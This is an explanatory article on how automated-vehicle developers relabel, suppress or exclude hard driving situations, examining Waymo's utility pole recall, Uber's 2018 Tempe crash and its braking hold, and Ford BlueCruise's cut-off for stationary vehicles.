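# Workarounds that reclassify hard driving situations in automated vehicles

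## How labels decide what an automated car does

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Its sensors return images, distances and speeds, which its software turns into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian on the left kerb, a bus ahead, a red light or a lane that ends. The name the software gives to an object, event or situation is its classification, or label, and much of what the car does next depends on it. For example, the car should make an emergency stop for a brick but not for a plastic bag that takes up the same amount of road.

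When a situation is too hard for the software to handle well, the developer can teach the system to drive it correctly, which is often slow. The developer can also use a workaround, which leaves the driving skill as it is and changes how the system labels, ranks, excludes or signals the situation. Developers call these changes features, mitigations or operational constraints, and a workaround can be a prudent choice or a poor one. Documented cases since 2018 involve Uber, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo, and many of the details come from crash investigations and recall filings.

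### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024 an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The crash caused some damage to the car but injured nobody. On 10 June Waymo reported a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its report on the standard form, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (NHTSA, 2024), covers 672 vehicles, all with the defect.

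Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for a collision. First, a pole or similar permanent object had to be within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge mapped between it and the driveable surface. Second, the perception system had to give the object "a low damage score". Third, the object had to be in the car's intended path, for instance during a pullover. Fourth, there had to be nothing else close by that the software would have avoided.

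The software must have detected the pole, since it can only score objects it has detected. In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, suggested that the software correctly identified a utility pole, but that a setting marked utility poles in general as acceptable to hit. He called his account of that setting speculation. Waymo's filing lists the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported".

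Waymo made two repairs. New software, which reached all the cars between 29 May and 3 June, improved the response to poles. New maps, in use across the fleet by 6 June, put a hard road edge between such objects and the driveable surface. The map repair works even if the score stays wrong, because the planner keeps the car off that strip of alley whatever is standing on it. Koopman called the map repair "a workaround only". In his view, the original map was accurate because the whole alley was driveable apart from the occasional pole.

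Nobody has documented any benefit from the low score. Damage scores are useful in general, since a car that treated blowing leaves like concrete would make little progress, but that doesn't justify giving a pole a low score. The Robot Report, a trade publication, described the software update as correcting an error, and the evidence fits an error better than a design choice. Koopman found it shocking that the mistake had passed review, simulation and road testing. He guessed that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the fault.

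The crash became public through a video interview with the passenger who was waiting for the car. The damage score became public only with the June filing, when every car already had the remedy. NHTSA (2024) wrote in its short summary of the recall that the system could fail to avoid a pole or similar object, but did not mention the score. Anyone who read only the summary could have thought the car crashed because it failed to detect the object.

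### From sensing to planning

The software's penalty for a collision is one of several things that depend on a label. Conventional driving software senses, tracks, predicts and plans in sequence, and each step uses the results of the one before. Companies rarely publish their settings, but the public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, includes the default values. These are not Waymo's or Tesla's values, but they show how a label can affect what a car does.

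According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed, even through rain, fog or dust. Detection software then picks out the objects present at a single moment and gives each a label such as car, bicycle, pedestrian or "unknown". The software can detect a hazard that is not there (a false positive), which leads the car to react needlessly, or miss a real one (a false negative), which leaves the car without a reaction to it.

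The tracking step gives each object a lasting identity and joins its detections into a path that shows where it is going, as Sun (2025) explains for the robotaxi developer Motional in *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy*. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* uses the label to choose a motion model, with different models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars, large vehicles and unknown objects. It also uses the label to limit which new detections can continue an existing track. By default, a track can continue if the label changes among car, truck, bus and trailer, or among motorcycle, bicycle and pedestrian, but not if it changes from one group to the other. An "unknown" track matches only "unknown" detections.

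If an object's label changes from car to bicycle, the old track ends and a new one starts with no history, so the tracker needs more observations to establish the object's speed again. Autoware's developers partly guard against this by running the pedestrian and bicycle models side by side, so that a track survives a change between those two labels. The tracker estimates a velocity for unknown objects but does not pass it on by default.

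An object's label determines how the car predicts its motion. According to Autoware's *map_based_prediction*, the software predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the road, and it assigns probabilities to keeping the lane or changing to the left or right. It predicts that a person will go straight on at constant speed, except around a crosswalk. A pedestrian or cyclist who moves towards a crosswalk, or stops near one, gets an additional predicted path to the other side. If someone standing at the kerb beside a crosswalk is labelled "unknown" instead of "pedestrian", the prediction does not include a crossing, and the planner has less reason to slow down.

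The planner chooses the car's path and speed. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes the planner's job as finding safe, rule-compliant routes, including decisions about lane changes, entry to intersections and stop lines. Labels determine which traffic rules the planner applies. A car must stop for a red octagon on a post at a junction but not for the same octagon on an advertisement, so the planner will apply the wrong rule if the octagon is mislabeled.

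Labels also switch particular responses on and off. Autoware's *Road User Stop* documents a module that stops the car for people and other road users in or near its path. By default, the module responds to pedestrians and bicycles but not to motorcycles or unknown objects. Other modules can still stop the car for a motorcycle. Autoware's general obstacle-stopping module has its own list of object types, and a module that monitors marked areas of road has a separate switch for each label, including animals. Still, the developers acknowledge that the road-user module "may fail to stop as expected" after a misclassification.

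Autoware's *Planning tuning*, a guide to adjusting the software, shows that changing one word in a settings file from "true" to "false" turns off the manoeuvre that steers the car around pedestrians. The car then moves differently even though its sensors and detector work exactly as before.

A label can also apply to a whole scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. A model that uses general knowledge to interpret images can flag the scene, and the car then takes another route or turns around. In a driverless fleet, a label such as "road blocked" can determine whether the car requests human help.

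Newer systems make such labels less explicit. In end-to-end learning, developers train the whole network on the final driving task, so a poor driving decision leads to corrections at every earlier step. Programmers used to choose the attributes of each object, such as a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal. Learned vectors, rows of numbers whose format emerges in training, have replaced those attributes, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, argues that the end-to-end approach suits judgments that are hard to code, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. But errors become hard to trace when a network has no intermediate outputs, as *Interpretable Decision-Making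 for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) examines a planner with no labelled intermediate stage. Many systems still have some explicit structure. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that influential designs retain object queries, maps of occupied space and safety filters, and Waymo keeps explicit objects alongside its learned features so that a separate layer can check each proposed path. Where no explicit label remains, a developer who wants a workaround has to change the training data, the training objective or the checks around the network, and outsiders will find that change harder to spot than a line in a settings file.

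### The braking threshold

Detection is rarely certain, so the software has to act on probabilities. Let p be the probability that a hazard ahead is real, and suppose that the car can only brake or carry on. Braking for nothing has a cost, C_false: discomfort, delay, and the chance that the driver behind runs into the car. Carrying on into a real hazard has a cost, C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

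- for braking, (1 − p) × C_false
- for carrying on, p × C_miss

Braking is the cheaper option when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_false + C_miss) > C_false, and so the rule is to brake when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this threshold for any decision between two classes. Under this threshold, acting on the less likely possibility can be the right choice. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

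If a developer assigns a penalty of 1 to false braking and 1,000 to a missed hazard, the car brakes whenever the estimated probability of a hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. With a threshold that low, it brakes for almost anything. Raising only the assumed penalty for false braking raises the threshold, so the car brakes less often.

| Assumed cost of false braking | Cost of a missed hazard | The car brakes when p exceeds |
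|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

If the detector gives a 5% probability of a hazard on 100 occasions, and its probabilities are accurate, five of the hazards are real. The car brakes all 100 times with the settings in the first two rows and never with those in the last two. Never braking makes the ride smoother by avoiding 95 false alarms, but the car also fails to brake for the five real hazards. Under the original penalties, switching from always braking to never braking removes 95 units of penalty and adds 5,000.

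Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other without improving perception. Better perception would reduce both kinds by pushing p towards zero for phantoms and towards one for real hazards. Passengers can easily confuse the two changes, because they notice false braking every week and a missed hazard perhaps never. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so dividing the penalty for a miss by ten has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for false braking by ten.

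The Phoenix pole is the extreme case. Elkan's general formula also assigns penalties to correct decisions, and stopping for a real object at least takes time. If the software assigns a collision no larger a penalty than the stop that would avoid it, the policy with the smallest penalty is never to stop, even when p equals one. A damage score close to zero could have this effect, and better detection would not help. Waymo's filing did not explain how the planner uses the score, and a real planner compares many paths and speeds, so the formula only illustrates the fault.

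### Who is driving, and within what limits

The right threshold depends on whether anyone is there to correct a mistake. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 (driver assistance), the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within set limits, with no human driver supervising. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system must also respond by itself when something goes wrong.

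Suppose that an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100 hazards that a driver assistance system misses. The effective weight of a miss drops from 1,000 to 10, and with false braking weighted at 1, the threshold for braking rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. A developer could defend that setting only while the driver is paying attention. If drivers catch 90 in 100, the effective weight is 100 and the threshold should be about 1%. With no driver, it returns to 0.1%.

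Waymo calls the attempt to reach full autonomy by improving a driver assistance system "a false summit". Waymo competes with firms that have taken that route, so its judgment deserves less weight. The arithmetic does support a narrower claim, that settings chosen for a car with a supervising driver need to be justified again when there is no such driver.

An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. In its filings, Waymo calls this the "scope of operation". An ODD might exclude freeways, snow or a particular district. Some limits, such as a ban on freeways, are easy to enforce because the map shows where the freeways are. Others depend on a label, since a car can stay out of a flooded lane only if something has labeled the lane as flooded.

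When a driverless car cannot or should not continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. Stopping is harmless in a parking bay but can be a hazard in a live traffic lane. Before stopping, the car may request remote assistance, in which a distant human supplies information or advice, such as confirmation that a lane is closed, while the car still does the driving. In remote driving, the distant human steers and brakes.

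### Five kinds of workaround

Relabelling an object or event changes how the rest of the software treats it. The map repair in Phoenix, for example, changed the label of a strip of alley from driveable to out of bounds. Relabelling is quick because every later step already has a response to the new label. It goes wrong when that response does not suit the actual object or event.

A developer can instead leave the label alone and delay or suppress the response. The best-known example is Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, whose software held back braking before a fatal collision in 2018. Milder forms are routine in engineering. Autoware's road-user module requires a detection to last 0.1 seconds and suppresses sudden stops by default. Its obstacle-stopping module cancels a stop that would need braking beyond a set limit, because its developers did not design it for emergency braking. Delay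 removes many false positives, which tend to be brief, but it equally delays the response to real hazards, and at 50 km/h a car covers nearly 14 metres in a second.

Changing which rule or priority applies matters when two demands conflict, such as stopping for a school bus and keeping up with traffic. A robotaxi can detect a hazard correctly and still give it the wrong priority. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the zone, or to both. The filing describes a defect rather than a deliberate choice, but it shows how much a car's behaviour can depend on the order of its priorities.

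Moving a situation outside the ODD means the car no longer has to handle it. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. A developer with that problem can keep its cars off such roads in heavy rain while it improves how they respond to flooding. This is often the most cautious course, but customers lose service, and it fails if the hazardous conditions develop before the restriction takes effect.

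In the remaining kind, the car switches on its hazard lights or sends a question to remote assistance instead of manoeuvring out of the difficulty itself. The lights help if other road users can see them and have room to act. Remote assistance can help if the answer comes in time, which is more likely for a car waiting at a closed road than for one already moving through a junction.

One change can fit more than one of these kinds. For example, lowering an object's damage score relabels it in perception and suppresses a response in planning. An ODD limit may take effect only after a remote human confirms what the car detected.

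## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). The ADS was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

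The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates crashes and makes recommendations but does not assign legal fault. Most of the evidence comes from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The car was in the right-hand lane at 44 mph (71 km/h). Herzberg was walking from its left to its right and had to cross a turning lane and the left through lane to reach the car's path. Uber's software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It labelled Herzberg a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" at different times, but never a pedestrian.

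| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Still after each switch, along the left lane when the label holds |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stays still |
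| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's way. It then planned to steer to the right of an object that it predicted would stay still. Herzberg was also walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The software detected an emergency only at that point. By then the car had travelled about 85 metres since the first detection, and it had slowed slightly only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

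### Why the software never predicted a crossing

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it had no record of Herzberg's movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the new label lasted another few tenths of a second, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would follow its lane. Both predictions were wrong, and the next change of label erased the history again.

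The software assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", treated it as static, and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. The final change of label, to "bicycle", produced a warning, but for the wrong reason, because the software predicted that a bicycle would ride along the car's lane when a woman was walking across it.

The software also assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it continuously labelled them as pedestrians. Without a crossing goal, its prediction for Herzberg depended on her past movement, which it discarded each time her label changed.

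The NTSB gave inconsistent explanations for why the software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributed the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk. In its analysis, it wrote that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The analysis is more convincing because the software assigned a label before a goal.

The loss of tracking history looks like a side effect of the design, since the investigators recorded no benefit that Uber sought from it. Autoware's tracker also starts afresh after some changes of label. The missing crossing goal is harder to excuse. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators for jaywalkers on a closed course, using motorised dummies, so in practice it relied on them to handle a hazard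 it knew about.

### The one-second hold

Uber's best-known workaround, called action suppression, was deliberate. The software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (rate of change in braking) above 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert them when the hold began.

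If the hazard was still there after the hold and the car could avoid the collision within its braking and jerk limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not avoid the collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

In Tempe, the hold lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during the hold and travelled about 18.7 metres (61 feet), which brought it from roughly 22 metres away from Herzberg to less than 4. The software then determined that the car could not avoid her, sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Investigators could not tell whether the slowdown began before Vasquez took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

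A rough calculation shows how much the hold cost. At the start of the hold the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s² over the remaining 22 metres, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph. But Uber's jerk limit ruled out such sudden braking. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds. Even with no hold, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the hold would have helped much more if Uber had raised the jerk limit too.

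Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the hold because it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The risk of rear-end crashes made this a reasonable concern. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The investigators did not say how many of the 25 followed sharp braking, so the figure does not show that false alarms caused them. They also did not say how many false alarms the hold suppressed.

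The NTSB accepted that a brief hold "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected to combining the hold with a design that did not brake for an unavoidable collision. The hold also applied only when the car needed to brake hard, which is when a lost second does the most harm. Concern about false alarms does little to justify what happened after the hold, when the software had checked the hazard for a second and still predicted a collision, but was not allowed to brake hard.

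### The operator and the Volvo's own brakes

The better argument for the hold is that a trained operator was there to brake. This makes a higher braking threshold easier to defend if the operator is paying attention. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before impact and did not look up for about five seconds. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information about the self-driving system, but its records showed no interaction at that point.

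Uber had reasons to expect this kind of lapse. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the ADS driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who broke its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others, but it rarely checked the camera recordings unless someone reported a problem. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

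In autumn 2017 Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people. Besides taking notes, a second person could have noticed a pedestrian or a driver looking at a phone.

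The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians. By design, both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could confuse each other, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber's system did not fully replace the Volvo's functions, which included braking to reduce the severity of a crash that could not be prevented.

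Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at 43 to 45 mph, at or just above the 43 mph limit of the system's pedestrian function. However, a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the general finding. Thatcham drove a standard XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

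The Volvo's brakes might therefore have prevented the death despite Uber's prediction errors and an inattentive operator. The hold was justified only if another safeguard was in place, and Uber had weakened both obvious ones.

### Uber's changes and its re-simulation

Uber stopped all its public-road testing the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state a week later, and Uber closed the Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

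The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber first shortened the action suppression delay, then removed it. The car could now brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

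Uber also kept the Volvo's warning and emergency braking on while its own system was driving. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command would take priority. The two systems had originally conflicted, but the companies resolved this within nine months of the crash.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the hold. This suggests the hold was not essential at 25 mph, but it provides little evidence about 45 mph, where the software has less time to check each hazard. Uber had also changed several other things, so the result does not isolate the effect of the hold.

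At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact. It would have predicted her crossing and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to avoid her.

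A car travelling at 45 mph can stop in about 80 metres by braking at an average of 2.5 m/s², about a third of Uber's old limit. The old software would not have counted braking this gentle as an emergency, so the hold on braking would never have started. Correct prediction mattered more in this crash than any change to emergency braking.

But the simulation was Uber's own test of a single crash that its engineers already knew in detail. It did not show how the new software would handle other pedestrians, or how often it would brake for people who did not intend to cross. The September version also included changes that Uber had planned before the crash, and the simulation did not separate their effects.

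### Disclosure and responsibility

The public first learned about the braking from the NTSB's preliminary report in May 2018. METRO Magazine quoted Uber's explanation that emergency braking was off while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) added that the system relied on the operator to intervene but was not designed to alert her. These early accounts oversimplified the design, because Uber's software could brake fairly hard after the hold if that would prevent the collision.

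The details of the hold and the discarded tracking history emerged only in November 2019, nearly 20 months after the crash, when the NTSB released its investigation documents. KPBS (2019) reported that the car had failed to recognise Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either design without a federal investigation into a death.

On 19 November 2019, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did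 not mention the hold or the tracking history in its statement of cause, but in separate findings it criticised Uber's handling of the software's limitations and its restrictions on emergency braking.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objected to this ranking. He argued that the NTSB correctly described a loss of vigilance as inevitable after so many routine trips, then inexplicably named the operator as the cause. His objection is strong because Uber designed the job and knew that operators used their phones. Still, Vasquez broke a rule she had been taught, and a person watching the road could probably have prevented the crash.

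The NTSB's six recommendations all concerned institutions:

- NHTSA should require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and should evaluate them on a continuing basis.
- Arizona should require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and should have experts review it before granting a permit.
- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
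- Uber should finish building a formal safety management system.

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows that the recommendation to the state administrators was closed in December 2020 and the one to Uber in April 2024. It lists no closing date for either recommendation to NHTSA. Another developer has acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

Prosecutors originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum prison sentence of one year, according to ABC15. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

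## Driver assistance that disregards stopped vehicles at high speed

Uber's test car was experimental, and its operator was paid to supervise it. Ordinary drivers supervise simpler automation, such as adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind slower traffic. On some cars, it does not slow down for a vehicle that is already stopped when the car approaches at motorway speed.

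Ford's BlueCruise, a well-documented example, is a driver assistance system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering and lets drivers take both hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles without braking, killing three people.

### Why stopped cars are hard for radar

A radar measures an object's distance and how fast the gap to it is closing. If a car is travelling at 70 mph, the gap to every sign, barrier and bridge ahead closes at 70 mph. The gap to a lorry travelling at 60 mph closes at only 10 mph, which distinguishes the lorry from the roadside. The gap to a stopped car also closes at 70 mph, so the software has to rely mainly on the direction and strength of the reflection to tell a car in the lane from a sign beside it or an overpass above it.

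Radar measurements of direction become less useful with distance. A 12-foot (3.7-metre) lane spans about 4.2 degrees of the radar's view at 50 metres, but only 1.4 degrees at 150 metres. At long range, a small error in the measured angle can make a roadside sign appear to be in the middle of the lane.

A camera can help by recognising the shape of a car, though this is harder in the dark. The Mach-E's software combines data from five radars and a forward-facing camera. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) notes that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary vehicle.

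### Ford's cut-off speed

Ford designed its cruise control "to inhibit any response to reported stationary objects" at or above 62 mph, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). The NTSB puts the cut-off at 65 mph. Neither agency explains the difference, but both Mach-Es were travelling faster than 70 mph.

The cut-off applies only to vehicles that Ford's software classes as stationary, meaning the sensors have never registered them as moving. If the car ahead brakes to a halt in a queue, the cruise control can still respond because the software has already tracked that car in motion. It does not respond to a car that broke down before the Mach-E came into range.

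Ford chose this deliberately. It told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and about the effect of sudden needless braking on surrounding traffic. It said it had balanced these risks in line with the rest of the industry. Neither agency's account includes the number of false alarms the cut-off prevents, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

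The rule is cruder than a high braking threshold because the cruise control will not brake for a stopped vehicle, however strong the evidence that the vehicle is there. It also lasts longer than Uber's one-second hold in Tempe because it applies as long as the car stays above the cut-off speed.

Above the cut-off, where the cruise control is designed not to brake for stationary vehicles, the Mach-E's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking can still respond. However, emergency braking requires the highest level of confidence from the combined radar and camera data. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level for a stationary vehicle when high speed, darkness and similar factors combine.

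Ford still allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, and up to 113 mph in the mode that requires hands on the wheel.

### The distance needed to stop

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) and a firm but not extreme 0.4 g (3.92 m/s²), that is

31.3² / (2 × 3.92) ≈ 125 metres.

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 47 metres first, for a total of about 172 metres.

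The BlueCruise recording module reports a vehicle ahead only if the sensors detect one within 150 metres. This is a reporting limit, and the sensors may not detect a stopped car that far away, so 150 metres is a generous detection distance to compare with the stopping distance.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 0.4 g | Stopping distance at 1 g | Time to confirm the hazard before braking at 0.4 g, if detected at 150 m |
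|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 52 m | 21 m | 4.9 seconds |
| 62 mph | 98 m | 39 m | 1.9 seconds |
| 70 mph | 125 m | 50 m | 0.8 seconds |
| 75 mph | 143 m | 57 m | 0.2 seconds |
| 80 mph | 163 m | 65 m | None |

The table partly supports Ford's reasoning. At 75 mph, the cruise control would have to start braking almost as soon as it detected something in range, when the object's label is least reliable. But the same figures raise doubts about offering hands-free driving at those speeds. Even late braking would also reduce the speed of the impact.

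Emergency braking needs much less room. A car like the Mach-E can brake at roughly 1 g at most on a dry road, which would stop it from 70 mph in about 50 metres, plus a few metres while the brakes build up force. A design that leaves stopped cars to the emergency system could therefore work if that system recognises them in time.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

The first crash was on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024. A Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it.

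The second crash was on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had probably broken down, and the driver of the Elantra had stopped to help. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, so investigators could not tell whether the sensors had detected the Honda. In Philadelphia, it recorded the last two seconds:

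- At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the software was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars.
- From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it reported no vehicle ahead.
- At 0.4 seconds, it reported a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Emergency braking required a 5.
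- In the last 0.2 seconds, it requested a collision warning, too late to be of any use.

Full braking over the last 15 metres would have reduced the impact speed to only about 60 mph. But two seconds before impact, the Ford was still 64 metres from the Elantra, and braking at 1 g from there could just have stopped it in time.

The data do not show that the cut-off caused either crash. In Philadelphia, the software reported the Elantra so late that the cruise control could have done little even without the cut-off. In San Antonio, the evidence is missing. In both crashes, the automatic braking system did not respond, so avoiding the collision depended on the driver.

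### The driver as the safeguard

Ford told Newsday that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. The owner's manual makes drivers responsible for watching the road at all times. The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver had adequate opportunity to spot the Honda and begin an evasive manoeuvre. It reached the same conclusion about the Philadelphia driver, and noted that her speed had reduced the time she had to see the stopped cars.

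But neither driver was attentive, and Ford's monitoring did not correct this. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze and triggers an alert after the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. At 70 mph the car covers 156 metres in that time, which is more than it needs to stop when braking at 0.4 g. A 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer.

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and looked at the screen for the other four seconds. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

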